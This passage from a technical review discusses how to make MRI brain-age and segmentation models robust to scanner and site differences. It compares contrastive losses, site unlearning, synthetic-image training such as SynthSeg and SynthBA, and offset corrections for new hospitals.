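where yₖ is the age of the person in scan k, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with the age difference. For an anchor aged 30 and a bandwidth of 5 years, the weight is 0.98 at age 31, 0.61 at 35, 0.14 at 40 and almost 0 at 60.

Let sₖ be the cosine similarity between the features of scan k and those of the anchor. Barbano and colleagues compared three losses. Each sums −log of a fraction over all scans k, weighting each term by a factor that depends on wₖ. The losses differ mainly in the fraction's denominator, which determines which scans move away from the anchor when scan k moves closer.

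| Loss | Fraction for scan k | Scans pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| y-aware | e^(sₖ) / Σₜ e^(sₜ), over all scans | All of them, including people closer to the anchor's age than k |
| Threshold | e^(sₖ) / Σₜ e^(sₜ), over scans with wₜ < wₖ | Only people further from the anchor's age than k |
| Exponential | e^(sₖ) / Σₜ e^(sₜ(1 − wₜ)), over all scans except k | All the others, but people close to the anchor's age only weakly |

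In the y-aware and exponential losses, the factor is wₖ divided by the sum of all the weights. The threshold loss divides wₖ by the sum of the weights in its own denominator.

Suppose a batch contains the 30-year-old anchor and scans of people aged 31, 35 and 60, all with a similarity of 0 to the anchor. The last two columns show how strongly and in which direction each loss pushes that similarity, calculated from the slope of the loss. Positive values mean that the scan moves towards the anchor.

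| Age | w | 1 − w | y-aware | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.28 | +0.61 |
| 35 | 0.61 | 0.39 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| 60 | almost 0 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.50 |

With the y-aware loss, the 35-year-old's scan barely moves, because the push from the denominator nearly cancels the pull towards the anchor. With the exponential loss, it moves clearly towards the anchor, but less than the 31-year-old's scan does. When the threshold loss pulls the 35-year-old's scan towards the anchor, the denominator contains only the 60-year-old's scan, but when it pulls the 31-year-old's, it also pushes the 35-year-old's away. The push is strongest on whichever scan in the denominator currently resembles the anchor most. Barbano and colleagues consider this unsuitable for a continuous label, since that scan may come from someone of nearly the same age as the anchor.

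None of the three formulas includes the site, so they can reduce site information only indirectly, by bringing together the features of people of the same age from different scanners. *Contrastive Learning with Continuous Proxy Meta-Data for 3D MRI Classification* (2021) introduced the y-aware loss and used it to pretrain a network on about 10,000 scans of healthy people. It reports that the network was less sensitive to site than supervised networks trained from scratch.

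### Results on OpenBHB

Barbano and colleagues tested the losses in the OpenBHB challenge, which scores models on age error at familiar and unfamiliar sites and on site accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 network on grey-matter maps. The table compares their results with those of the same network trained directly to minimise the absolute age error. Errors are in years.

| Training | Error, training sites | Error, other sites | Site accuracy |
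|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.67 | 4.18 | 6.7% |
| Direct, after ComBat | 4.15 | 4.76 | 4.5% |
| y-aware loss | 2.66 | 4.10 | 6.6% |
| Threshold loss | 2.95 | 4.10 | 5.7% |
| Exponential loss | 2.55 | 3.76 | 5.1% |

The exponential loss reduced the error at new sites by 0.42 years compared with direct training. With DenseNet, it reduced that error from 7.13 to 4.43 years but raised the error at the training sites from 2.55 to 2.85 years.

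ComBat lowered site accuracy further but made the age predictions worse. baobablab explains that the challenge organisers harmonised only the training scans, because the correction needs ages and site labels that are unavailable for the test scans. The network was therefore trained on corrected scans and tested on uncorrected ones, which may partly explain the worse age predictions. Barbano and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes site effects only partially.

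The choice of input mattered more than the choice of loss. With quasi-raw images, the directly trained ResNet had an error of 2.85 years at new sites, lower than any contrastive model in the table.

The exponential loss was the least sensitive to the choice of weights. Across four settings, its combined challenge score ranged from 1.54 to 1.83, compared with 1.82 to 2.48 for the y-aware loss and 1.74 to 3.03 for the threshold loss (lower is better). A Gaussian weight with a bandwidth of 2 years worked best for all three. Barbano and colleagues compared these settings on the challenge's test scans, so the chosen setting's scores are probably a little better than they would be on new scans.

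### Adding more datasets

Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (2025; final version in *Pattern Recognition Letters*, 2026), adding scans from ADNI, OASIS-3 and ICBM, an international brain-mapping collection, to those from OpenBHB. The four collections contain 20,647 scans of 7,045 people, but the researchers trained the age models only on the 10,590 scans of healthy people. The table gives the results on the OpenBHB challenge with and without the three added collections.

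| Loss | Other sites, OpenBHB only | Other sites, all data | Training sites, all data | Site accuracy, OpenBHB only | Site accuracy, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.18 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| y-aware | 4.10 | 2.53 | 2.61 | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Threshold | 4.10 | 2.21 | 2.90 | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Exponential | 3.76 | 2.25 | 2.71 | 5.1% | 5.4% |

More data helped far more than a better loss. With more data, the error of direct training at the other sites fell by 1.75 years, leaving it only 0.18 years higher than the error with the exponential loss. On separate test sets from the four collections, direct training had lower errors on OpenBHB and ICBM, while the exponential loss had slightly lower errors on ADNI and OASIS-3.

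The "other sites" are absent from OpenBHB's public training data, but they are new to the larger models only if none of them contributed to ADNI, OASIS-3 or ICBM. For three of the four losses, the error at these sites fell below that at the training sites. The participants' ages could explain this, because errors depend on the age range. A developer who wants to know how much varied training data helps at a hospital absent from that data would still need to rule out an overlap with those three datasets.

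Site accuracy rose most with direct training and stayed below 6% only with the exponential loss. Barbano and colleagues suggest that the other contrastive losses push some scans too far apart, which allows scanner noise into the features. But site accuracy reached only 6.0% with the threshold loss, which had the lowest error at the other sites, so the small differences in site accuracy are little help in choosing a model.

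The researchers also tested whether better age models make better starting points for diagnosis. They fine-tuned models on ADNI to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Accuracy at predicting age correlated almost perfectly with accuracy at diagnosis for models pretrained with the exponential loss (r = 0.99), but only weakly for directly trained models (r = 0.10). One possible reason is that direct training discards anatomical information once it no longer improves the age estimate, though the researchers did not test this.

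A high correlation does not mean high diagnostic accuracy. When the researchers used the brain-age gap to detect Alzheimer's disease, the contrastive models reached an AUC of 0.82 on ADNI and 0.73 on OASIS-3, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for direct training. The training data included scans from both datasets, so these figures do not measure how well the gap would detect disease on an unfamiliar scanner.

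### Adding a penalty for site

A contrastive loss can include an explicit penalty for site information. Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, propose one called FairKL. Applied to brain scans, it would work as follows. Take an anchor and all the scans with the same label, and measure how far their features lie from the anchor's. If site has no influence, scans from the anchor's own site should be no closer than scans from elsewhere. FairKL compares the two sets of distances, treating each as a bell curve:

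penalty = ½ [ (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / σ₂² − log(σ₁² / σ₂²) − 1 ],

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances within the site, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of the distances to other sites. If the means are 0.4 and 0.6 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the penalty is 2. If the means are equal but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, it is 0.32. An earlier penalty, EnD, compares only the means and would miss the second difference. FairKL needs no additional classifier, so it avoids the contest between encoder and site classifier that can make adversarial training unstable.

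Barbano and colleagues tested FairKL on photographs and handwritten digits, not on brain MRI. In the hardest digit test, the background colour matched the digit in 99.9% of the training images but was random in the test images. Ordinary training reached 11.8% accuracy, barely above chance. A contrastive loss alone reached 33.2%, and adding FairKL raised this to 90.5%. A scanner that almost perfectly predicts the diagnosis would be as strong a shortcut as the colour was, but a scanner effect is much harder to separate from anatomy than a plain background is from a digit.

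The 2022 brain-age paper proposes adapting such penalties to continuous labels as future work. The 2025 extension used the exponential loss without such a penalty, so whether FairKL would help with brain scans remains untested in this line of work.

### When age differs between sites

Removing all site information makes age prediction less accurate when sites scan people of different ages. Suppose two equally large sites have mean ages of 30 and 70, and the features contain no information about site. The predicted ages depend only on the features, so they must have the same average, c, at both sites. The mean absolute error is then at least |c − 30| at the first site and |c − 70| at the second. These bounds add up to at least 40, so the mean error over both sites is at least 20 years, which is about what predicting 50 for everyone would give.

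For two sites of equal size, the error of a site-independent prediction is at least half the difference between their mean ages. A better network or more scans from the same groups cannot lower this limit. The same reasoning applies to diagnosis. If 80% of the people at one site and 20% at the other have dementia, a classifier that uses only site-independent features must predict dementia equally often at both.

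A better goal is for the features not to reveal the site among people of the same age. Features can then still differ between the two sites to the extent that the people differ in age. A low site score across people of all ages is a poor target because features that carry information about age can also help predict the site. baobablab notes that on OpenBHB, site accuracy after ComBat nearly matched the accuracy of predicting site from age alone, and a model cannot go below that level without losing information about age.

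Dinsdale and colleagues put this into practice by applying the second and third updates only to people in the age range that both sites share, while still using everyone for the age-prediction update. To test this, they removed people from the UK Biobank and OASIS training sets until the ages overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years. They then tested the networks on people of all ages from both datasets. Each cell gives the error in years on UK Biobank and then on OASIS.

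| Overlap | Ordinary training | Unlearning on everyone | Unlearning on the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.5 / 15.5 | 6.11 / 4.44 | 5.49 / 4.37 |
| 10 years | 9.66 / 13.6 | 4.20 / 4.29 | 3.93 / 4.04 |
| 15 years | 8.91 / 10.4 | 3.82 / 4.39 | 3.75 / 3.99 |

Ordinary training probably failed because the scanner indicated the age group in the training data but not in the test data. With the full training sets, ordinary training gave errors of only 3.30 and 4.00 years. Unlearning on everyone removed most of this problem, and restricting it to the overlap lowered the errors by up to another 0.6 years. Site could be predicted with 100% accuracy after ordinary training, 56–58% after unlearning on everyone and 50–53% after unlearning on the overlap.

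Unlearning on everyone still worked because the limit above applies to groups of different ages, and the test groups had similar ages. On the training scans, the age-prediction update also counteracts the removal of age information, so the network probably never became fully independent of site.

In another test, the success of unlearning depended on which people were used for it. The researchers trained a network to predict age while unlearning both scanner and sex, on data arranged so that 80% of the people below the median age were women and 80% of those above it were men. Unlearning on everyone made training unstable after about five passes through the data. The age-prediction errors rose from 3.45 to 5.25 years on UK Biobank and from 4.85 to 5.62 on OASIS, and the scanner remained fully predictable. With a subset in which sex was balanced across ages at each scanner, the errors were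 3.53 and 4.53 years, and scanner and sex could be predicted with only 52% and 54% accuracy, close to chance.

Even if two sites share an age range, the site classifier may still use signs of ageing to tell them apart. For example, both sites might have scanned people between 60 and 70, but most were near 60 at one site and near 70 at the other. Matched sampling solves this by drawing the same number of people from each site in every narrow age band, such as one or two years. It leaves fewer scans for unlearning, and it assumes that the encoder should ignore the same features in 30-year-olds that it learns to ignore in 60-year-olds.

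Contrastive losses have a related weakness. If nearly all the 30-year-olds come from one scanner, most pairs of similar age also share that scanner, and the network can use scanner cues to bring them together. Sampling each batch so that people of similar age come from several sites would reduce this problem. FairKL also needs people with the same label at different sites, since otherwise it has no distances to compare.

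A network can also be trained to ignore age, for example when a disease classifier should not rely on it. Dinsdale and colleagues tried this with a network that predicted sex. They divided age into one-year classes and trained the encoder until the age classifier gave all of them similar probabilities. Accuracy for sex hardly changed, from 96.3% to 95.9%, while the age classifier's error on UK Biobank rose from 3.3 to 17.5 years. Guessing the mean age would give an error of only about 6 years, so the increase shows that this classifier stopped working, but it doesn't measure how much age information a newly trained one could recover. Sex was an easy case because it was largely unrelated to age in these data. Dementia becomes more common with age, so a network that removed all age information would also lose some signs of the disease.

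If the sites share no ages, there is no overlapping group to use for unlearning. Dinsdale and colleagues think the only solution is to get additional scans from each scanner, acquired with the same protocol. These scans don't need diagnoses or outlines, because unlearning uses only the scanner's name. In the example where dementia patients were scanned at a clinic and healthy volunteers at a research site, the developer could scan some volunteers at the clinic and match them by age to volunteers from the research site. Unlearning on only these two groups would target the scanner without penalising the signs of dementia.

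## Augmentation and synthetic training images

Augmentation alters the training images at random. Unlike unlearning, which can target only scanners that supplied training scans, it can also prepare a network for scanners absent from the training data. If the contrast and sharpness of a person's scan change each time the scan is used in training, the network cannot rely on them to predict that person's age or diagnosis.

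### Altering real scans and generating new ones

Ordinary augmentation makes mild changes to real scans. *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) describes a typical recipe for training a network to recognise scans of the same person. With intensities between 0 and 1, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.03 and raised every voxel's intensity to a power between 0.84 and 1.20 (a gamma change), each with a probability of 70%. They added a bias field with a probability of 50%, blur with 40% and ghosting with 7.5%. They applied these changes during training, whereas Mielcarz and colleagues used similar ones to test encoders that were already trained.

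The strongest of these gamma changes turns a voxel value of 0.5 into 0.44 or 0.56. Gamma changes also keep voxels in the same order of brightness. A network trained this way on T1-weighted scans therefore learns from slightly different T1-weighted scans, but never from one in which white matter is darker than grey matter.

Domain randomisation starts from label maps, which record the anatomical structure at each voxel but no brightness. A generator fills each structure with a random brightness, so the left hippocampus may be bright and the right one dark. Hoffmann (2025), in *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, distinguishes this from realistic simulation, which aims for images that look like real scans. Domain randomisation deliberately varies images beyond the realistic range so that scans from unfamiliar machines fall within the range of the training images.

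The harmonisation method in *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* applies random nonlinear intensity changes to real scans, then blends each result with the original in a random proportion. This varies contrast far more than a gamma change does, but keeps detail that a label map lacks.

### The SynthSeg recipe

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained the segmentation tool of that name without any real images. Each training step works as follows.

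1. Pick a label map at random and deform it. The program rotates, shifts, stretches and shears the map, then warps it smoothly. For the warp, it draws random vectors on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, interpolates between them and integrates the result, which prevents holes and folds.
2. For each structure, draw a mean brightness between 0 and 255 and a standard deviation between 0 and 35. Fill the structure's voxels with random values from that bell curve.
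3. Multiply the image by a smooth random bias field, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and apply a random gamma change.
4. Choose a slice direction, spacing and thickness at random. Blur the image to imitate thick slices, reduce it to the chosen spacing, and resample it to 1 mm voxels.
5. Let the network outline the structures in this image, compare its outlines with the deformed label map from step 1, and update its weights.

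The label map in step 5 matches the image exactly because the image was generated from it, even if the map was an inaccurate segmentation of the original person. Billot and colleagues could therefore add 1,000 automatic segmentations from HCP and ADNI to 20 manual ones. Training used a new image at each of 300,000 steps and took about a week on one GPU.

Step 2 removes contrast as a usable cue. Let p(v | k) be the probability that a voxel in structure k has brightness v. Because the program draws brightness in the same way for every structure, p(v | k) is the same for all of them and equals p(v). By Bayes' rule,

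p(k | v) = p(v | k) × p(k) / p(v) = p(k).

In the synthetic images, the brightness of a single voxel thus does not indicate which structure it belongs to, whereas on real T1-weighted scans a bright voxel is probably white matter. The network has to use shape, position and the boundaries between structures. Similarly, if the generator draws contrast in the same way for patients and volunteers, a dementia classifier cannot use the contrast of the clinic's scanner to identify the patients.

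Billot and colleagues compared SynthSeg with the same network trained on real T1-weighted scans, using ordinary augmentation with deformations, bias fields and intensity changes similar to SynthSeg's. The table gives average Dice scores. The network trained on real scans cannot segment scans that are not T1-weighted.

| Test scans | Real T1 scans, ordinary augmentation | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|
| T1, same dataset as the manual training maps | 0.91 | 0.88 |
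| T1, ADNI | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| T1, seven other public datasets | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T1, 15 people from another dataset | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| T1, 8 people from another dataset | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| T2 | – | 0.86 |
| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | – | 0.78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices | – | 0.76 |

SynthSeg scored 0.03 lower on familiar scans and 0.01 to 0.04 higher on the other T1-weighted sets. The smallest gains mean little, because most of the reference outlines came from FreeSurfer and Billot and colleagues regard scores above 0.85 as equally good. SynthSeg helps much more on other contrasts and thick slices. A hospital that acquires only standard T1-weighted scans may gain little from domain randomisation.

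SynthSeg was less accurate when trained on more realistic images. Retraining it for each test set with images that imitated the set's contrast and resolution lowered Dice by 0.026 on average. Leaving out the bias field lowered Dice by 0.037, and leaving out the deformations lowered it by 0.043.

SynthSeg also preserved a disease effect across contrasts. In 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 controls, the difference in hippocampal volume was 1.40 standard deviations on T1-weighted scans and 1.24 on FLAIR scans with 5 mm slices. FreeSurfer's estimate from the T1-weighted scans was 1.38.

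### Predicting age from synthetic images

Deforming a label map is harmless for segmentation because the correct outlines move with it. But when a model is trained to predict age, the age label stays the same however much the deformation changes the brain. Stretching a brain by 10% in every direction enlarges it by 33%, and shrinking it by 10% removes 27% of its volume, which could resemble atrophy. Hoffmann cites brain age as an example of a task that ordinary training usually suits better.

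In *SynthBA*, Puglisi, Rondinella and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by allowing only rotations and shifts. They took label maps from healthy people aged 6 to 95 in five datasets and sampled every five-year age band equally. One version of SynthBA used fully random contrast. The other drew each region's brightness from distributions estimated on real T1- and T2-weighted scans, which gave varied but more realistic images.

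They tested both versions on new people from the same datasets and on OASIS-3, which they had kept out of training. Its T2-weighted and FLAIR scans had clinical resolution, with slices up to 6 mm thick. For comparison, they trained networks on real scans using a contrastive age loss from Barbano's group. The table gives errors in years.

| Model | T1, training datasets | T2, training datasets | T1, OASIS-3 | T2, OASIS-3 | FLAIR, OASIS-3 |
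|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, real T1 scans | 3.2 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 11.3 | 5.9 |
| Contrastive, real T2 scans | 16.5 | 3.4 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 15.3 |
| SynthBA, random contrast | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| SynthBA, realistic contrast | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

On standard T1-weighted scans, the realistic version of SynthBA was 0.6 years less accurate than the T1 specialist in the training datasets and 0.4 years less accurate on OASIS-3. The fully random version was 1.3 and 0.9 years less accurate. But SynthBA's errors stayed between 3.8 and 6.3 years on every type of scan, while the specialists' errors often exceeded 10. The ages in OASIS-3 have a standard deviation of 9 years, so guessing the mean age would give an error of about 7 years, which SynthBA improves on only modestly.

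Puglisi and colleagues describe the realistic version of SynthBA as consistently better, though it did worse on T2-weighted scans from the training datasets. Its advantage on other scans does not necessarily contradict the SynthSeg experiment, because the realistic versions of SynthSeg imitated one contrast at a time, while the realistic SynthBA drew on two.

### Converting scans to a standard image first

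Another approach standardises the age model's input and leaves its training largely unchanged. SynthSR, a network from the same family as SynthSeg, turns a clinical scan of almost any type into a synthetic MPRAGE image with 1 mm voxels. In *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs*, Valdes-Hernandez, Laffitte Nodarse and colleagues (2023) combined SynthSR with DeepBrainNet, using 6,281 scans of 1,559 patients from a Florida hospital system.

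Without further training, DeepBrainNet's error on the synthetic images was 11 to 13 years. The researchers therefore retrained it on real and synthetic MPRAGE images from 1,109 of the patients. The table gives its errors for patients outside this group.

| Original scan | Input to DeepBrainNet | Error (MAE, years) |
|---|---|---|
| MPRAGE | Original | 5.86 |
| MPRAGE | Synthetic | 6.89 |
| FLAIR | Synthetic | 6.81 |
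| T2 | Synthetic | 7.21 |
| T1, thick slices | Synthetic | 8.81 |
| T2 gradient echo | Synthetic | 16.67 |

In the first two rows, converting a scan that needed no conversion added about one year of error, although this difference was not statistically significant. T2-weighted gradient-echo scans failed completely. They all came from one scanner at one site, and neither the scanner nor the sequence was in the retraining data. Other scan types from that site worked much better, so the sequence is a more likely cause than the site.

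A synthetic image can also look clean when the original scan is bad. In one case, SynthSR produced an image with no apparent problems from a very noisy scan, but the age predicted from it was far from the ages predicted from the patient's other scans. Quality control must therefore include the original scan.

Biondo, Bennallick and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI*, compared the two approaches directly. They scanned 23 healthy adults on a 3 T scanner and two portable 0.064 T scanners. Where the table gives two errors, there is one for each portable scanner.

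| Model and scan type | 3 T, original | 0.064 T, original | 0.064 T, after SynthSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthBA, T1 | 8.2 | 12.9 / 11.9 | 8.2 / 10.9 |
| SynthBA, T2 | 7.4 | 6.9 / 6.7 | 9.9 / 11.5 |
| brainageR, T1 | 5.0 | 11.8 / 13.7 | 7.5 / 8.1 |
| DeepBrainNet, T1 | 6.5 | 19.3 / 18.3 | 13.8 / 12.0 |
| MIDI-model, T1 | 12.0 | 9.9 / 11.4 | 13.2 / 13.3 |

SynthSR made brainageR usable on the portable scanners, but it made SynthBA worse on T2-weighted scans and did not help the MIDI-model. Whether converting scans helps therefore depends on the age model and the scan type, so each combination needs testing.

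SynthBA's ability to handle any contrast also has limits. On the portable scanners, its error was almost twice as large for T1-weighted scans as for T2-weighted scans of the same people. They were 20 to 69 years old, so guessing the middle age for everyone would give an error of about 12 years, no worse than SynthBA's on the portable T1-weighted scans. Even at 3 T, its error on T1-weighted scans was 3.2 years larger than brainageR's, a much bigger loss of accuracy than Puglisi and colleagues found. Predicted and actual age were about equally correlated for both models (0.89 and 0.91), which suggests that SynthBA's predictions were mainly shifted or compressed. With only 23 people, the exact differences are uncertain.

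The portable results may also be slightly optimistic. Biondo and colleagues merged two scans from each portable scanner into a sharper image and used the person's 3 T scan to align them. A clinic with only a portable scanner would not have that 3 T scan. But a single coronal T2-weighted scan worked about as well, with errors of 7.3 and 6.8 years.

### Segmenting the brains of infants and young children

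Random contrast is especially useful in infancy because the contrast between grey and white matter reverses as myelin forms. Hoffmann, Zöllei and Dalca explain in *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (2025) that the two are hard to tell apart on T1-weighted scans between about six and eight months. The contrast also reverses at different times in different areas, so in one scan the cortex can look bright at the front of the brain and dark at the back.

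A generator that gives each tissue a single average brightness cannot fully reproduce such mixed contrast. The BabySeg model is therefore trained on both synthetic images and real scans with altered intensities. A smooth random lookup table maps each brightness in the real scans to a new one, which changes the contrast but keeps brightness differences within a tissue.

BabySeg's training data came from 67 infants aged one to nine months and 758 newborns, many of them preterm. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it on 20 other newborns from the same project and on two datasets not used in training, with ten newborns and 15 children up to about five years old. BabySeg was generally one of the two most accurate methods. Both competing tools had average Dice scores far below 0.70 in several tests, but BabySeg never did.

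BabySeg's two competitors, Infant-SynthSeg and BIBSNet, also learned from synthetic images, so the comparison does not show how much random contrast helped. *BIBSNet* describes a fixed set of 740 synthetic examples made from 84 participants' data, while BabySeg generates new ones throughout training. BIBSNet failed on a 4.7-year-old, probably because the child's brain was too large for the template used to align it.

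BabySeg succeeded on children up to four years older than any in its training data, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a few children in one dataset. The brain doubles in volume during the first two years, growing 26% in each direction. BabySeg's random scaling changes each direction by at most 10%, so scaling alone cannot enlarge a newborn's brain to a toddler's size. The smooth warps add variation, and the older infants in the training data cover part of the size range. BabySeg does not outline CSF, and it requires the user to align a child's scans with each other beforehand.

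### Making adult scans resemble neonatal ones

In *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization*, Moore, Leijser and colleagues (2026) used a targeted contrast change, whereas BabySeg uses random ones. Their study concerns image reconstruction, which turns a scanner's raw k-space data into an image. Scanners can save time by recording only part of k-space, and a network can learn to fill in the rest. Raw data from newborns are scarce, so the researchers trained on 50 T2-weighted adult scans and tested on 30 neonatal ones.

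To imitate newborn scans, the researchers divided the voxels of each adult image into three groups by brightness, roughly corresponding to white matter, grey matter and CSF. They then inverted the grey- and white-matter intensities, softened the boundaries and converted the result back to k-space. One network was trained only on ordinary adult scans, and another was trained on both ordinary and altered scans. A third was trained on the same mixture, with adversarial training to discourage features that reveal whether a scan had been altered.

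The table gives structural similarity (SSIM), then peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. Higher is better for both.

| Training | Newborns, 4× faster | Newborns, 8× faster | Adults, 4× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult scans | 0.866 / 32.7 | 0.766 / 26.3 | 0.938 / 38.0 |
| Ordinary and altered scans | 0.895 / 33.5 | 0.814 / 29.6 | 0.940 / 38.4 |
| Both, with adversarial training | 0.924 / 34.0 | 0.848 / 29.4 | 0.937 / 35.3 |

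The altered scans improved both measures on newborns without harming results on adults. Adversarial training raised structural similarity further but lowered the adult PSNR by about 3 decibels, roughly doubling the squared error. Moore and colleagues call the loss on adults modest, a description that fits the structural similarity better than the PSNR.

A neonatal specialist found all the fourfold reconstructions adequate for clinical interpretation and none of the eightfold ones. At fourfold speed, she ranked the network trained only on ordinary adult scans above the one that also used altered scans, although both measures favored the latter. Because the experiment did not compare the altered scans with scans given random contrast changes, it cannot show that resemblance to newborn scans caused the improvement. The altered scans still had adult anatomy, and the experiment did not test whether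 the method helps with segmentation or diagnosis.

### Limits of random contrast

In the dementia example, any age difference between patients and volunteers remains in their label maps after the generator randomises the contrast. The maps may also contain errors caused by the scanner. If the clinic's scanner makes a segmentation program draw the cortex too thick, every patient's label map has that error, and a classifier can learn it from the synthetic images. Wachinger and colleagues could identify datasets from volumes and thicknesses alone, so a site probe is still needed.

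Random contrast does not reproduce ageing either. Random warps make brains more varied, but they do not selectively enlarge the ventricles of older people. When Billot and colleagues added the 1,000 automatic label maps, many from older people, Dice rose by 0.019 on ADNI and by 0.047 in the 30 ADNI participants with the largest ventricles. A developer who wants a model to work on 80-year-olds or toddlers should include label maps from those ages.

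Some generators change anatomy with age. *FlowLet* (2026) describes one that creates a complete scan for a requested age. Adding its scans to real training scans lowered a brain-age model's error for healthy people aged 44 and over. As with rebalancing the ages, however, the synthetic scans of 80-year-olds may carry traces of whichever scanner supplied most of the real scans at that age.

The most serious limit of synthetic images for diagnosis is that they lose intensity information. Images generated from a label map without a lesion label show no white matter lesions. Billot and colleagues pasted lesion labels into half of their training maps, and leaving these out lowered Dice by 0.039 on ADNI and FLAIR scans, where lesions were common. Even with a lesion label, a network trained on fully random brightness cannot learn that these lesions are bright on FLAIR. SynthBA's label maps divide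 the brain into 32 regions, so its training images lack any sign of ageing that changes the signal within a region but not the region's outline.

Synthetic images also omit some features of real scans. Hoffmann warns that poorly simulated ringing, movement and other artifacts can cause failures. Routine examinations often combine thick-slice scans taken in several directions, each covering a different part of the head. *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding* (Muhammad et al., 2026) points out that existing methods do not fully capture this geometry.

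Mixing real and synthetic scans, as BabySeg does, can preserve some of the information that synthetic scans lack. For a diagnosis that depends on brightness, milder changes to real scans are the safer starting point. Hoffmann recommends training an identical network on real data and comparing the two on several small sets of real scans. If these sets include a held-out site and patients with the disease, the comparison can show whether randomizing contrast has removed a scanner cue or a sign of illness.

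## Adapting a model to a new hospital or age group

Augmentation prepares a model for scanners its developer has never seen. Once a new hospital can supply some scans, the developer can also adjust the model to them. The adjustments range from estimating one number to retraining every weight.

| Adjustment | Numbers estimated locally | Local data needed | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
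| Subtract the average error | 1 | Healthy controls | The same error for everyone |
| Correct slope and offset | 2 | Healthy controls of all relevant ages | Errors that change steadily with age |
| Retrain the last layer | Hundreds or thousands | Labelled scans, including patients if the target is a disease | Poor use of good features |
| Fine-tune the whole network | Up to many millions | More labelled scans | Features that do not suit the new scans |

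### Subtracting the average error

In *Contributing factors to advanced brain aging in depression and anxiety disorders*, Han, Schnack and colleagues (2021) used the simplest adjustment. They studied 65 healthy controls and 220 patients from the Netherlands Study of Depression and Anxiety (NESDA). ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans, had trained their brain-age model on anatomical measurements from 2,188 healthy people, none of them from NESDA.

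The model overestimated the controls' age by 8.18 years on average. The cortex measured thinner in the NESDA scans than in ENIGMA's scans of healthy people of similar age, and the model predicts older ages for people with thinner cortices. Han and colleagues therefore subtracted 8.18 years from the predictions for both patients and controls. The R² values before subtraction in this table were calculated from the means and standard deviations they report.

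| | Controls | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap before subtraction, years | 8.18 | 10.86 |
| Mean gap after subtraction, years | 0 | 2.68 |
| R² before subtraction | −0.25 | −0.71 |
| R² after subtraction | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| MAE after subtraction, years | 5.97 | 6.73 |
| Correlation with age, before and after | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Before the subtraction, the model was less accurate than guessing the controls' mean age for everyone. Afterwards, its MAE was about 2 years lower than that of the guess. Subtraction does not change the correlation or the difference between patients and controls, so it does not help a study that only compares the two groups.

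The offset is an estimate. The controls' gaps had a standard deviation of 7.27 years, so with 65 controls the offset has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 7.27 / √65 = 1.8 years. The margin would be 3.2 years with 20 controls and 4.5 years with 10.

The voxel-level model in *Local Brain-Age* needs healthy controls from each clinical site, which the paper lists as a drawback. The controls are needed because a scanner effect can shift the average gap between predicted and actual age away from zero. Without them, a hospital could not tell such a shift from the effect of disease in its patients.

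### What one offset leaves uncorrected

In NESDA, age bias remained after the subtraction. The correlation between gap and age was −0.32 in the controls, which means the gap fell by about 0.24 years for each year of age. After subtraction, a healthy 25-year-old would still have an average gap of about +3.8 years, and a healthy 55-year-old would have an average gap of about −3.4 years.

The patients were 3.4 years younger than the controls, so age bias alone would give them an extra gap of about 0.8 years. Han and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, sex, education and scanning location in their later analyses. The difference in gap between patients and controls then fell from 2.68 to 1.75 years and was not statistically significant. It became significant, at 2.63 years, when they also adjusted for antidepressant use.

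An offset estimated from healthy people also works for patients only if the scanner shifts both groups' predictions by the same amount. If patients move more during the scan, or if the local sequence shows their lesions differently, the extra error stays in their gap and looks like an effect of disease. Estimating the offset from the patients would be worse, because subtracting their average gap of 10.86 years would make their mean gap zero and remove any effect of the illness.

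NESDA used three Philips scanners but applied a single offset to all three. One location supplied 18% of the controls and 35% of the patients. If its scanner made everyone look 3 years older than the other two, the single offset would leave a false difference of about half a year between patients and controls. Including location in the analysis prevents this, but a clinic that reads individual predictions needs a separate offset for each scanner.

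### Correcting the slope as well

With enough local controls, a developer can refit the slope-and-offset correction for age bias. For the NESDA controls, the reported figures imply a line of roughly

predicted age = 0.76 × age + 18.

A prediction of 56 then becomes (56 − 18) / 0.76 = 50. This removes the average error at every age if the error changes linearly with age. But dividing by the slope enlarges the random errors, so the root mean square error among the controls would rise from 7.3 years with the offset alone to about 9.0. Guessing the controls' mean age for everyone would give 9.8. For comparing groups, an offset for each scanner and an adjustment for age are usually enough.

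Correcting a local scanner effect requires fitting the line to data from people scanned at that site. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* used the same formula but fitted the line to its training data, which can correct age bias but not a shift that appears only on a new scanner.

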